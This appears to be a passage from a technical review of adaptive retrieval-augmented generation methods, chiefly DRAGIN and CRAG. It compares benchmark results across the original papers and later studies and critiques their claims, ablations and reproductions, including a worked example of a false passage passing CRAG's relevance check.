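Su and colleagues tested DRAGIN on 1,000 questions each from 2WikiMultiHopQA, HotpotQA and StrategyQA, and on 954 from IIRC. The IIRC questions are about texts that leave out some of the facts needed for the answer. The researchers generated answers with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 and with Vicuna-13B, a chatbot derived from Llama. These models are small and weak by the standards of 2026. For retrieval, they searched Wikipedia with BM25, a long-established method that matches words. The table gives exact match as a percentage, or accuracy for StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions.

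| Model and dataset | From memory | Plain RAG | Search every sentence | FLARE | DRAGIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 18.7 | 24.5 | 27.0 | 22.4 | 30.4 |
| Llama-2-13B, HotpotQA | 22.3 | 26.3 | 26.7 | 18.0 | 31.4 |
| Llama-2-13B, StrategyQA | 65.0 | 65.4 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 68.9 |
| Llama-2-13B, IIRC | 16.8 | 19.6 | 17.1 | 13.8 | 18.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 14.6 | 16.9 | 18.9 | 14.3 | 22.0 |
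| Llama-2-7B, HotpotQA | 18.4 | 16.4 | 21.4 | 14.9 | 23.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, StrategyQA | 65.9 | 64.5 | 62.9 | 62.7 | 64.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, IIRC | 13.9 | 18.7 | 17.8 | 13.6 | 19.2 |
| Vicuna-13B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 14.6 | 17.0 | 18.8 | 15.7 | 25.2 |
| Vicuna-13B, HotpotQA | 22.8 | 25.4 | 18.5 | 9.2 | 28.8 |
| Vicuna-13B, StrategyQA | 68.2 | 68.6 | 62.2 | 59.9 | 68.7 |
| Vicuna-13B, IIRC | 17.5 | 21.7 | 10.3 | 11.7 | 22.3 |

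The paper's abstract claims superior performance on all tasks, but DRAGIN leads in only ten of the twelve rows. With Llama-2-13B on IIRC, plain RAG did better, by 19.6 to 18.5. With Llama-2-7B on StrategyQA, DRAGIN scored 64.1, below both plain RAG (64.5) and the model's memory (65.9). Two of the ten leads are also tiny: one question out of 1,000 for Vicuna on StrategyQA, and about five out of 954 for Llama-2-7B on IIRC. The clear gains are on the multi-step questions of 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA, where DRAGIN beat plain RAG by 3.4 to 8.2 points. (Llama-2-7B and Vicuna have identical memory scores on 2WikiMultiHopQA, down to the fourth decimal of F1, so one of them is probably a copying error.)

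DRAGIN made between 2.5 and 4.8 searches per question, against one for plain RAG. The paper reports that it searched less often than methods that search on a fixed schedule. This holds for all three models on 2WikiMultiHopQA. On StrategyQA, DRAGIN with Llama-2-13B made 4.79 searches per question, compared with 4.89 for searching after every sentence. With Llama-2-7B, it searched slightly more often than the every-sentence method, 4.63 times against 4.55. With these two models, the trigger fired about once per sentence on StrategyQA, so it was hardly selecting when to search, and documents help little on that dataset.

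### Did the timing or the query produce the gain?

Su and colleagues tested the two parts of DRAGIN separately. In the first test, on IIRC, every method used the last complete sentence as its query, and only the trigger varied.

| Trigger | Llama-2-13B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|
| FLARE's probability threshold | 12.8 | 9.7 |
| After a fixed number of tokens | 15.5 | 9.9 |
| After every sentence | 17.1 | 10.3 |
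| DRAGIN's score | 18.7 | 19.6 |

In the second test, on HotpotQA, they kept DRAGIN's trigger and changed the query.

| Query | Llama-2-13B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Last 25 tokens | 24.1 | 21.4 |
| Last sentence | 25.5 | 21.6 |
| Everything written so far | 25.2 | 22.1 |
| Last sentence without doubtful words (FLARE) | 26.2 | 22.5 |
| Words with the most attention (DRAGIN) | 31.4 | 28.8 |

DRAGIN's version came first in both tests, but neither table includes plain RAG. On IIRC, plain RAG scored 19.6 with Llama-2-13B and 21.7 with Vicuna, higher than DRAGIN's trigger with a simple query. On HotpotQA, it scored 26.3 and 25.4, again higher than every combination of DRAGIN's trigger with another query, though sometimes only slightly. Good timing alone therefore did not beat a single search on the question. On HotpotQA, the attention-based query made the difference, adding at least five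 points over any other query. On IIRC with Llama-2-13B, it added nothing. The complete method scored 18.5, compared with 18.7 for the trigger with the last sentence as its query.

The choice of retriever mattered about as much. When Su and colleagues replaced BM25 with SGPT, a dense retriever, exact match with Llama-2-13B fell from 31.4 to 26.4 on HotpotQA, from 30.4 to 27.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 18.5 to 16.9 on IIRC. DRAGIN's queries are strings of keywords, which may suit BM25's word matching better than a dense retriever trained on ordinary sentences.

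The paper also reports that the threshold has little effect. As θ rose from 0.3 to 1.0, exact match stayed between 29.3 and 30.4. The paper labels this table HotpotQA, but it almost certainly shows 2WikiMultiHopQA. At θ = 0.6, the table gives an exact match of 30.4 and an F1 of 39.31, which are the main results for 2WikiMultiHopQA, while those for HotpotQA are 31.4 and 42.38. The paper's settings also list a threshold of 0.6 for 2WikiMultiHopQA and 1.2 for HotpotQA, which is outside the table's range. The evidence of stability therefore covers only one model and one dataset. A less flattering reading is that the exact moment of the search hardly matters on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

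The paper and Su and colleagues' code page also give different settings for Llama-2-13B on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which anyone repeating the experiment would have to resolve. The paper lists a threshold of 0.6 and queries of 25 tokens, while the sample settings on the code page are 1.2 and 40.

### An independent test of 35 methods

*Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* compares eight published methods for deciding when to search, including FLARE and DRAGIN, with 27 general-purpose measures of a model's uncertainty. It tests all 35 with Llama 3.1-8B, BM25 and Wikipedia on 500 questions from each of six datasets. The general measures are much simpler than DRAGIN. One is the average entropy of the tokens in an answer, another is the highest entropy of any token, and another is the similarity of several answers to the same question. A classifier trained on questions from the same dataset uses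 the measure to decide whether the system searches once or not at all.

The table gives accuracy. "Best simple measure" is the best of the 27 for each dataset, picked after seeing the results, so its accuracy is slightly overstated. The last row shows a system that retrieves documents exactly when the model needs them.

| Method | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | Musique |
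|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 44.6 | 17.6 | 63.6 | 31.8 | 28.6 | 10.6 |
| Plain RAG | 49.6 | 31.2 | 61.0 | 37.4 | 41.0 | 10.0 |
| FLARE | 45.0 | 23.8 | 64.8 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 9.0 |
| DRAGIN | 48.0 | 29.8 | 66.6 | 45.6 | 43.0 | 13.4 |
| Search at every step | 47.8 | 26.8 | 60.8 | 45.4 | 43.8 | 13.8 |
| Best simple measure | 51.2 | 31.8 | 66.2 | 38.4 | 41.4 | 10.4 |
| Perfect decision | 60.8 | 36.0 | 73.6 | 50.0 | 46.0 | 16.4 |

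The first three datasets consist of questions about a single fact. The simple measures beat DRAGIN by 3.2 points on Natural Questions and 2.0 on SQuAD, and trailed it by 0.4, or two questions, on TriviaQA. DRAGIN also did worse than plain RAG on Natural Questions and SQuAD.

Questions in the other three datasets require several facts, and DRAGIN beat the simple measures by 7.2 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 1.6 on HotpotQA and 3.0 on Musique. The paper calls the two approaches comparable on such questions, which understates the gap on 2WikiMultiHopQA. But the lead seems to come from searching several times rather than from DRAGIN's trigger. A method that searches at every step of its reasoning scored within 0.8 points of DRAGIN on all three datasets and beat it on two.

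DRAGIN's trigger did save searches on these datasets. It made 2.6 to 3.2 per question, while searching at every step took 3.5 to 4.4. But it needed more calls to the language model, 5.1 to 6.3 per question against 3.5 to 4.4. Over all six datasets, DRAGIN averaged 2.5 searches and 5.0 model calls per question, while average entropy used 0.8 searches and fewer than two model calls. Model calls usually cost more than searches, so DRAGIN can cost more overall even when it searches less.

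The study also tested whether each method's score reflects what the model knows. It recorded which questions the model answered correctly from memory, then computed the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a method ranks a question the model can answer above one it cannot. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Method | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | Musique |
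|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAGIN | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Highest entropy of any token | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Average entropy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

DRAGIN's signal was close to guessing on TriviaQA and on all three of the harder datasets. The most informative comparison is with the highest entropy, which resembles DRAGIN's score without the attention and stopword factors. Those factors did not help on this test. The test is not entirely fair to DRAGIN, which looks for the point in an answer where a fact is missing, whereas the AUC concerns the question as a whole. But DRAGIN would still need to search more on questions that the model cannot answer, and there is little sign of this in these figures.

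Simple measures also have problems. Training the classifier on one dataset and using it on another usually lowered accuracy by less than 4%, but the ability to recognise what the model knew fell much further, and the systems searched more often. In a separate test, annotators rated the usefulness of answers to 1,659 real questions from users of a commercial product on a scale from 0 to 1. Always searching scored 0.736 and never searching scored 0.442. Using average entropy cut searches to 42% of questions, but usefulness fell to 0.601. Another simple measure kept usefulness at 0.728 but searched for 91% of questions. Perfect decisions about when to search would have scored 0.743 while searching for 48%. The test did not include DRAGIN.

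### DRAGIN as a baseline on newer models

Later papers often use DRAGIN as a baseline. Their results favour their own methods, but their comparisons of DRAGIN with plain RAG and with the model answering from memory are still useful. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ran the released code of DRAGIN and FLARE with the three sizes of OLMo-2, an open model. The table gives exact-match scores.

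| Model and dataset | From memory | Plain RAG | FLARE | DRAGIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 22.6 | 29.7 | 20.3 | 17.5 |
| OLMo-2-13B, HotpotQA | 24.4 | 29.7 | 15.3 | 19.5 |
| OLMo-2-32B, HotpotQA | 22.0 | 29.5 | 28.3 | 17.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 20.1 | 23.7 | 22.9 | 22.8 |
| OLMo-2-13B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 28.5 | 28.9 | 26.2 | 28.5 |
| OLMo-2-32B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 33.3 | 37.4 | 32.0 | 33.3 |

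On HotpotQA, where DRAGIN had beaten plain RAG in 2024, it scored below the model alone in the rerun, at all three model sizes. With Llama-3-8B it scored 20.0, while the model alone scored 20.3. These results are hard to reconcile with the independent test, in which DRAGIN raised Llama 3.1-8B from 28.6 to 43.0 on the same dataset. The two studies used different versions of Llama and different measures, and exact match penalises correct answers in the wrong format. DRAGIN also depends on settings chosen for particular models, so a rerun with unsuitable settings could understate its performance. At the least, an operator cannot assume that DRAGIN's original gains carry over to another generator.

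DRAGIN also did little for medical questions. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared it with step-by-step reasoning from memory on four sets of multiple-choice questions, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. Across the eight comparisons, DRAGIN's effect ranged from a loss of 2.0 points to a gain of 3.4. On MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, it gained 1.3 points with Qwen and 1.7 with Llama, while searching at every step gained 28.3 and 25.7. Both methods searched the same collection, which GPT-5.1 had prepared for the purpose, so the documents don't explain the gap. DRAGIN also searched often enough to make a difference, with 3.5 and 3.9 searches per question, against 5.1 and 7.0 for searching at every step. Its searches must have come at the wrong moments, used poor queries, or both.

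Ma, Rao and colleagues (2026) report the weakest result for DRAGIN in *IntrAgent*, where they asked 315 questions about the contents of scientific papers. Across seven models, DRAGIN scored 42.5% to 46.9%, while three versions of plain RAG scored 58.4% to 64.3%. This is weaker evidence against DRAGIN than it seems, because five of the models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, do not give users the attention weights that DRAGIN requires, so Ma and colleagues had to adapt the method. Su and colleagues list this dependence on attention weights as a limitation. The questions also asked for details of one given paper, such as the wavelength of a laser, which a model is unlikely to remember, so deciding when to rely on memory has little value in this task.

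### Catching confident errors

Cases like the hypothetical model that is nearly certain of Sean Paul do occur. In an example from Min and colleagues, a model wrongly named Mario Camerini as the director of a film. DRAGIN assigned low uncertainty to the name and high uncertainty to "II", which the model had copied from the question.

QuCo-RAG decides when to search from counts in the model's training text, which is public for OLMo-2, instead of from the model's confidence. Before the model writes, the system searches if the names in the question are rare in that text. After each sentence, it checks whether the names that the sentence connects ever occur near each other in the text. If they never do, it searches and has the model rewrite the sentence. With OLMo-2-7B on HotpotQA, QuCo-RAG reached an exact match score of 35.3, compared with 29.7 for plain RAG. Its advantage was largest on questions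 about names that occur at most ten times in the training text. On those questions, DRAGIN and FLARE searched but scored about the same as the model answering from memory, while QuCo-RAG scored 10 to 17 points higher.

A count of zero is a good warning, but a higher count doesn't confirm the answer, since two names can occur together for many reasons. Shaggy and Sean Paul are both Jamaican singers of the same era, so a large text collection probably mentions them together often, and the check would let the wrong answer through.

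Zhao and colleagues' method, PULSE, instead measures how much the model's internal state changes from one layer to the next during each reasoning step. A small classifier, trained on 1,173 labelled questions, predicts from these measurements whether the step contains a factual error. On new MedMCQA questions, its AUC was 0.74 with Qwen and 0.75 with Llama, compared with 0.63 and 0.54 for entropy. PULSE searches only at the flagged steps. It scored 81.7% and 83.7% on MedMCQA, compared with 58.3% and 63.7% for DRAGIN, and made fewer than three searches per question.

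Another approach is to train the model to mark where it is uncertain. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model most for correct answers without a marker, less for correct answers with one, and penalised wrong answers without one. When the model writes a marker, a second check decides whether to search at that point. The system sent 15.1% of wrong answers to a search before training and 88.2% afterwards.

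### Uncertainty after the first search

DRAGIN keeps scoring tokens after the first search, but entropy is less reliable once the prompt contains documents. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) found in *INTRYGUE* that correct answers based on the documents can still have high entropy. In DRAGIN, this could trigger a needless second search, which would replace the passages that supplied the right answer.

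*When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) reports that measures based on token probabilities can also make the opposite error, missing unsupported answers when the search has returned little, because the model then fills the gaps from its own memory. On 875 human-checked answers, one such measure, perplexity, had an average AUC of only 0.584.

A false document can make the trigger fail too. Once the prompt contains the passage that credits Sean Paul, the model only has to copy the name, and copying tends to produce high probability and low entropy. DRAGIN would then not search again.

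## Grading the retrieved documents: CRAG

Neither SKR nor DRAGIN checks the documents it retrieves. CRAG (Corrective Retrieval-Augmented Generation) adds this check. A small model reads each retrieved document alongside the question and scores its relevance. Depending on the scores, the system keeps the useful parts of the documents, discards them all and searches the web, or does both. The generator needs no extra training, so an operator can add CRAG to an existing RAG system. (The abbreviation has a second meaning. *CRAG* (2024), the Comprehensive RAG Benchmark, is a set of test questions unrelated to this method.)

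### From ten scores to one of three actions

The retrieval evaluator is T5-large, a 0.77-billion-parameter language model that Yan and colleagues fine-tuned for this task. The retriever usually returns ten documents per question. The evaluator scores each one separately against the question, from −1 (irrelevant) to 1 (relevant), so it cannot detect contradictions between documents.

Two thresholds turn the ten scores into one of three actions:

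- Correct: at least one document scores above the upper threshold. The system keeps the retrieved documents and filters out their less useful parts.
- Incorrect: every document scores below the lower threshold. The system discards them all and searches the web.
- Ambiguous: all other cases. The system filters the documents, searches the web as well, and gives the generator both results.

Yan and colleagues tested CRAG on four datasets and set the thresholds for each by experiment. PopQA, from *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), consists of short questions built from templates, such as "What is Michael Shelley's occupation?" Yan and colleagues used only its questions about obscure subjects, whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 100 views a month. In Biography, the model writes the life story of a named person. In PubHealth, it judges whether health claims are true or false, and in ARC-Challenge,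 it answers multiple-choice science questions.

| Dataset | Upper threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.59 | −0.99 |
| PubHealth | 0.5 | −0.91 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.5 | −0.91 |
| Biography | 0.95 | −0.91 |

The lower thresholds are close to the bottom of the scale. On PopQA, CRAG discards the retrieved documents only if all ten score below −0.99. Yan and colleagues added the Ambiguous action after finding in early experiments that, with only the other two actions, results depended heavily on the evaluator's accuracy. With two actions, one wrong score can make the system replace good documents with web search results, or keep bad ones.

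### Filtering the text and searching the web

Even a relevant document contains sentences that do not help answer the question. CRAG therefore cuts the documents into strips of a few sentences, leaving documents of one or two sentences whole. The evaluator scores each strip's relevance to the question. The system drops strips that score below −0.5, keeps at most five of the rest, and joins them in order.

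The released code can split passages after a fixed number of words, at the ends of sentences, or not at all. The sample command on Yan and colleagues' code page doesn't split them, so anyone who runs it unchanged filters whole passages.

For a web search, ChatGPT first reduces the question to at most three keywords. "In what city was Billy Carlson born?" becomes "city, Billy Carlson, born". The system takes the top five Google results, and the evaluator selects the relevant paragraphs. Yan and colleagues give preference to Wikipedia results because other web pages may be biased or unreliable. Nothing else in CRAG depends on where a text comes from.

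It suits PopQA, whose questions come from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, but it suits other subjects less well. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025) reports a test on political claims in which CRAG's web search ran in 70.1% of cases. CRAG scored 37.24%, while the same model scored 50.57% without documents.

### How a false passage gets through

The Michael Shelley in PopQA's question is a singer-songwriter. Suppose that a search returns nine passages about other people, each scoring −0.9, and one passage about the right man that wrongly calls him a film director. This passage scores 0.7. (The scores and the false passage are invented.) With the PopQA thresholds, CRAG proceeds as follows:

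1. The highest score, 0.7, is above 0.59. One such score is enough, so the action is Correct.
2. Because the action is Correct, the system does not search the web.
3. The system cuts the passages into strips and scores them. If the strips score about the same as the passages they come from, those from the nine unrelated passages fall below −0.5 and the system drops them. The strips of the false passage remain.
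4. The generator receives the question and the false passage alone, and probably answers "film director".

If the search had returned a tenth unrelated passage instead of the false one, all ten scores would have been −0.9. This is above the lower threshold of −0.99, so the action would have been Ambiguous. The system would have searched the web and might have found an article about the singer. The false passage therefore puts a wrong answer into the prompt and also prevents the search that could have corrected it.

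The thresholds for the other datasets give these results for the same scores.

| Thresholds | Nine unrelated passages and the false one | Ten unrelated passages |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Correct | Ambiguous |
| PubHealth and ARC-Challenge | Correct | Ambiguous |
| Biography | Ambiguous | Ambiguous |

With the Biography thresholds, a score of 0.7 is too low for Correct, so the system searches the web and the generator receives the false passage alongside the search results. Those results may contain the right answer, though the generator may still use the false passage. A higher upper threshold therefore gives some protection but causes more web searches, and it does not help against a false passage that scores 0.96.

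Requiring only one high score is reasonable if the documents are true, because the generator needs only one supporting document. An average would be a poor substitute because it would be −0.74 here, and just as low if the tenth passage were the only true and useful one.

### What the evaluator learned

Yan and colleagues trained the evaluator on PopQA, which names the Wikipedia article about each question's subject. For each question, a passage from that article served as a positive example, labelled 1. They randomly selected negative examples, labelled −1, from the other passages the retriever returned, which resembled the question but were not relevant to it. They kept 1,399 of PopQA's roughly 14,000 questions for testing and trained on the rest, then used the same evaluator on the other three datasets without retraining it.

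The labels therefore record whether a passage comes from the right article. A passage from the article on Michael Shelley is a positive example even if it never mentions his job. The evaluator thus learned to recognise passages on the right topic, whether or not they contain an answer. It did not learn to detect false statements, because none of the negative examples was a false statement about the right subject. Nothing in this training would lead it to score the passage that names Rikrok above the one that names Sean Paul. The name of the Correct action is misleading, since it means only that some document seems relevant.

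Yan and colleagues also compared the evaluator with ChatGPT on PopQA, measuring how often each judged the retrieval results correctly.

| Evaluator | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained T5-large | 84.3% |
| ChatGPT, asked directly | 58.0% |
| ChatGPT, told to think step by step | 62.4% |
| ChatGPT, given worked examples | 64.7% |

This comparison favours T5-large, which had learned the labelling rule from thousands of examples. According to the code page, the researchers labelled the training and test sets in much the same way, based on which article a passage came from. The prompts instead asked ChatGPT whether a document had "exact information to answer the question". If a passage came from the right article but lacked the answer, ChatGPT would have been right to reply "no", but the test would have counted this as an error. Even with its advantage, T5-large misjudged about one case in six, on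 questions of the same kind as those in its training.

Some developers now use a large language model as the evaluator. LlamaIndex's *Corrective RAG Workflow* template uses GPT-4 to grade relevance and Tavily, a commercial service, to search the web. This avoids training an evaluator, and developers can ask GPT-4 whether a passage contains an answer. But such a system shares little with the original CRAG beyond the order of its steps, so CRAG's published scores are not evidence of how well it works.

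### Evidence that the evaluator matches names

*Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yalavarthi, 2026) examines the released evaluator with SHAP, which estimates how much each input token raises or lowers a model's output. Yalavarthi paired the question "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?" with the Wikipedia article about Feilden and with a passage about mitochondria. With the Wikipedia article, the token "Henry" raised the score by 0.150 and "occupation" by 0.109. With the mitochondria passage, "Henry" lowered the score by 0.280. Yalavarthi concludes that the evaluator mainly checks whether the name in the question also appears in the document.

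The analysis covers only nine question-document pairs, three for each action, so it suggests this explanation but does not establish it. The explanation fits the training labels, since looking for the subject's name is an easy way to tell whether a passage comes from the subject's article.

In one of the nine cases, the evaluator gave a low score to a factually correct document for the question "Who directed Titanic?", and the first part of the film's title lowered the score most. Yalavarthi suggests that film titles were rare in the training data, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because PopQA includes questions about films, such as who directed *Black*. Film titles are often ordinary words, which may make them harder to match than personal names.

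Matching names also gives little protection against people who share a name. In one case from *When Not to Trust Language Models*, GPT-3 correctly answered from memory that Michael Shelley was a singer-songwriter. The retriever then found a passage about another Michael Shelley, an applied mathematician, and with that passage in the prompt, GPT-3 answered that he was a mathematician. In the paper's tests, retrieval turned a right answer into a wrong one on 10% of PopQA questions. Judging from examples, the most common reason was a document about the wrong person or thing.

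CRAG's training may have helped a little here, because the mathematician has a separate article and a passage from it would be a negative example for this question. But the question does not specify which Michael Shelley it is about, so no evaluator could tell from the question and the passage alone whether the passage is about the right one.

### Scores in the original paper

Yan and colleagues used two generators, Llama-2-7B and the version of it that Asai and colleagues trained for Self-RAG. The table shows accuracy as a percentage, except for Biography, which uses FactScore, the share of a biography's individual statements that a reference source supports.

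| Dataset | Llama-2-7B, plain RAG | Llama-2-7B, CRAG | Self-RAG's model, plain RAG | Self-RAG's model, CRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 50.5 | 54.9 | 52.8 | 59.8 |
| Biography | 44.9 | 47.7 | 59.2 | 74.1 |
| PubHealth | 48.9 | 59.5 | 39.0 | 75.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.4 | 53.7 | 53.2 | 68.6 |

CRAG scored higher in all eight comparisons. With Llama-2-7B on PopQA, its lead was 4.4 points, or about 62 of the 1,399 questions. The model scored 14.7 on these questions without retrieval, so retrieval contributed far more than CRAG's check on the retrieved documents.

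The largest gain, 36.6 points on PubHealth, probably does not come mainly from better documents. PubHealth asks for a verdict of true or false, so guessing would score about 50, but plain RAG scored 39.0 and 48.9. According to the paper's appendix, Llama-2-7B often failed to reply "true" or "false", which counts as a wrong answer. Changing the prompt can therefore change the score on this dataset even if the documents stay the same.

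The wording of the prompt also affected the results on PopQA. With Self-RAG's model, CRAG led plain RAG by 19.0 points in an earlier version of the paper but by 7.0 in the final version. CRAG's own score barely changed, from 59.3 to 59.8, while plain RAG's rose from 40.3 to 52.8. Yan and colleagues revised the prompt in October 2024 to improve both methods and make the generator follow instructions better, according to their code page. If the revision explains the change, nearly two-thirds of the original lead came from a prompt that lowered plain RAG's score. With Llama-2-7B, the lead grew from 2.1 points to 4.4 between the two versions.

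### Which parts of CRAG helped

Unlike plain RAG, CRAG filters text, searches the web, and chooses between the two. Yan and colleagues ran tests that help separate these effects. In one, they gave plain RAG the web results as well, and in others they made CRAG take the same action for every question. These are the scores for Llama-2-7B on PopQA.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 50.5 |
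| Plain RAG with web results added | 52.2 |
| Always Correct (filtered documents, no web search) | 52.4 |
| Always Incorrect (web search only) | 47.0 |
| Always Ambiguous (filtered documents and web search) | 52.7 |
| CRAG | 54.9 |

Adding web results to plain RAG gained 1.7 points, and filtering the retrieved documents gained 1.9. Doing both for every question gained 2.2, which is less than the sum of the two gains. Using the evaluator to choose an action for each question added another 2.2 points, or about 31 questions. The evaluator's choices therefore account for about half of CRAG's lead over plain RAG, and a fixed routine could have achieved the rest.

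Web search alone scored lower than plain RAG, even though the search prioritises Wikipedia pages and the evaluator selects the paragraphs. Discarding the retrieved documents is therefore risky unless they are useless, which is a good reason to set the lower threshold so close to −1.

The earlier version of the paper has more detailed tests, in which Yan and colleagues removed one part of CRAG at a time. With all its parts, CRAG scored 47.3 with Llama-2-7B and 59.3 with Self-RAG's model. The table shows how many points the score fell after each removal.

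| Part removed | Llama-2-7B | Self-RAG's model |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of the retrieved documents | 8.4 | 12.3 |
| Keyword rewriting before the web search | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Selection of paragraphs from the web pages | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Correct action | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Incorrect action | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Ambiguous action | 1.6 | 0.8 |

"Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation" tests the effect of removing each of CRAG's three actions. When Correct or Incorrect was removed, the questions that would have triggered it went to Ambiguous instead. When Ambiguous was removed, a single threshold divided all the questions between Correct and Incorrect.

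In these tests, filtering the text mattered much more than the choice of action. The benefit of filtering looks smaller in the final version, where filtering alone beat plain RAG by 1.9 points. The experiments are not identical, but the earlier version's weaker prompt may have made the model more easily confused by extra text. A model that handles long prompts better would probably gain less from filtering.

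### A robustness test without false documents

Yan and colleagues also tested the effect of a worse retriever by randomly removing some of the accurate retrieval results and measuring accuracy on PopQA at several levels of retrieval quality. They compared Self-RAG with Self-CRAG, which is Self-RAG with its documents replaced by CRAG's output. Both lost accuracy as retrieval quality fell, but Self-CRAG lost less.

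This test suits CRAG because when the good documents are missing, those that remain are mostly irrelevant, and the evaluator was trained to give irrelevant passages low scores. The system then searches the web, and Wikipedia often has the answers to PopQA's questions. Yan and colleagues did not add any false documents, so the result shows how CRAG performs when the retriever misses the answer, but not how it handles distracting documents.

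In the CRAG paper's introduction, Yan and colleagues describe the evaluator as reviewing both the relevance and the reliability of documents, but their experiments support only the claim about relevance. They list better detection of wrong knowledge and the risk that web searches introduce misleading text as problems for further study.

### What CRAG costs

On PopQA, CRAG took 0.512 seconds per question and plain RAG took 0.363, an increase of about 40%. These times exclude retrieval and data processing, where CRAG adds its slowest steps. For each question graded Incorrect or Ambiguous, the system calls ChatGPT for keywords, queries a paid search service and downloads up to five web pages. CRAG's total time and expense therefore depend mainly on how often the evaluator grades the first search Correct.

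In Yalavarthi's experiments with the original evaluator and thresholds, 45.6% of PopQA questions received one of the two grades that call for a web search. On ARC-Challenge, 88.3% of questions were graded Ambiguous, which is one of those two grades.

An operator may also have to train an evaluator. PopQA made this easy, because each question comes with the title of the right Wikipedia article. Most collections of company documents have no such labels, so somebody would have to create them. A public web search may not find the answers for such collections either.

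### A reproduction with free components

Yalavarthi rebuilt CRAG without paid services, using Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) as the generator, the Wikipedia API instead of Google, and simple rules instead of ChatGPT to extract keywords. The rebuild used the evaluator that Yan and colleagues had released, with the PopQA thresholds of 0.59 and −0.99. The table shows accuracy.

| System | PopQA | ARC-Challenge |
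|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 51.4 | 84.8 |
| CRAG | 54.4 | 85.2 |
| CRAG with Wikipedia search | 53.2 | not tested |

The reproduction of CRAG scored 54.4 on PopQA, 3.0 points above plain RAG, or about 42 more correct answers on 1,385 questions. The original paper reported a gain of 4.4 points and a score of 54.9. Yalavarthi takes the similar scores as a sign that CRAG's correction mechanism matters more than the generator. That conclusion is doubtful, because the reproduction includes CRAG's evaluator and filter but not its web search.

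The comparison with plain RAG is also uneven, because plain RAG received only the highest-ranked document, whereas CRAG could pick the best strips from all the documents the retriever returned. Some of the 3.0 points may come from having more text to choose from. Yalavarthi ran each experiment once, so the results also include some random variation. On ARC-Challenge, the gain of 0.4 points is about five questions out of 1,172, too few to show an improvement.

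### Accuracy for each action

The reproduction also reports how often the version without web search chose each action on PopQA and how accurate its answers were. The numbers of right answers are calculated from the accuracy percentages.

| Action | Questions | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 754 | 589 | 78.1% |
| Ambiguous | 379 | 73 | 19.3% |
| Incorrect | 252 | 91 | 36.1% |

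Yalavarthi describes the 78.1% as an improvement of 26.7 points over plain RAG's 51.4%. But the 78.1% covers only the questions that the evaluator graded Correct. It gives that grade when the search has gone well, and plain RAG would also do better than usual on those questions. The 51.4% also covers the other 631 questions, which are harder.

Plain RAG answered about 712 questions correctly in total, and CRAG answered about 164 correctly in the Ambiguous and Incorrect groups. If plain RAG had also answered 164 correctly in those groups, it would have answered 548 of the 754 questions in the Correct group correctly, or 72.7%. CRAG's lead in the Correct group would then be about 5 points rather than 27. This is a rough estimate, because the paper does not report plain RAG's accuracy in each group.

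The table shows that answers were correct four times as often when the evaluator's grade was Correct as when it was Ambiguous. An operator could use the grades to warn users about doubtful answers, even without changing what the generator reads.

The system did better on the Incorrect group than on the Ambiguous group. It discarded the documents for the Incorrect group, so the model answered from memory, but for the Ambiguous group it gave the model documents that the evaluator had doubts about. This might mean that giving the model doubtful documents is worse than giving it none, but the two groups also contain different kinds of question.

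### Why searching Wikipedia lowered the total

When Yalavarthi added the Wikipedia search, accuracy in the Ambiguous group rose from 19.3% to 23.0%. (The paper gives the gain as 4.7 points, but it is 3.7.) Total accuracy fell from 54.4% to 53.2%, although the roughly 14 extra correct answers in the Ambiguous group should have raised it to about 55.4%.

If both figures come from the same run, the other two groups must have lost about 30 correct answers between them, possibly because the search also ran for the Incorrect group and replaced the model's memory, which had been right 36.1% of the time, with poor results. Random variation between runs may also have contributed.

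Yalavarthi concludes from the Ambiguous group's low score that a web search is essential for these questions, but the evidence is weak. The search found a page for 82.3% of them, yet more than three-quarters of the answers were still wrong. A commercial search engine might have found better pages. In the original paper, adding web results to plain RAG raised accuracy by 1.7 points.

### Which questions CRAG gets wrong

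The results on PopQA also differ greatly between types of question.

| Question about | Accuracy | Most frequent action | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 85.8% | Correct | 274 |
| Sport | 73.0% | Correct | 196 |
| Occupation | 61.2% | Correct | 121 |
| City | 54.3% | Correct | 175 |
| Author | 40.2% | Ambiguous | 234 |
| Composer | 32.6% | Ambiguous | 46 |
| Director | 28.9% | Ambiguous | 90 |
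| Genre | 22.3% | Ambiguous | 112 |
| Religion | 5.0% | Correct | 40 |

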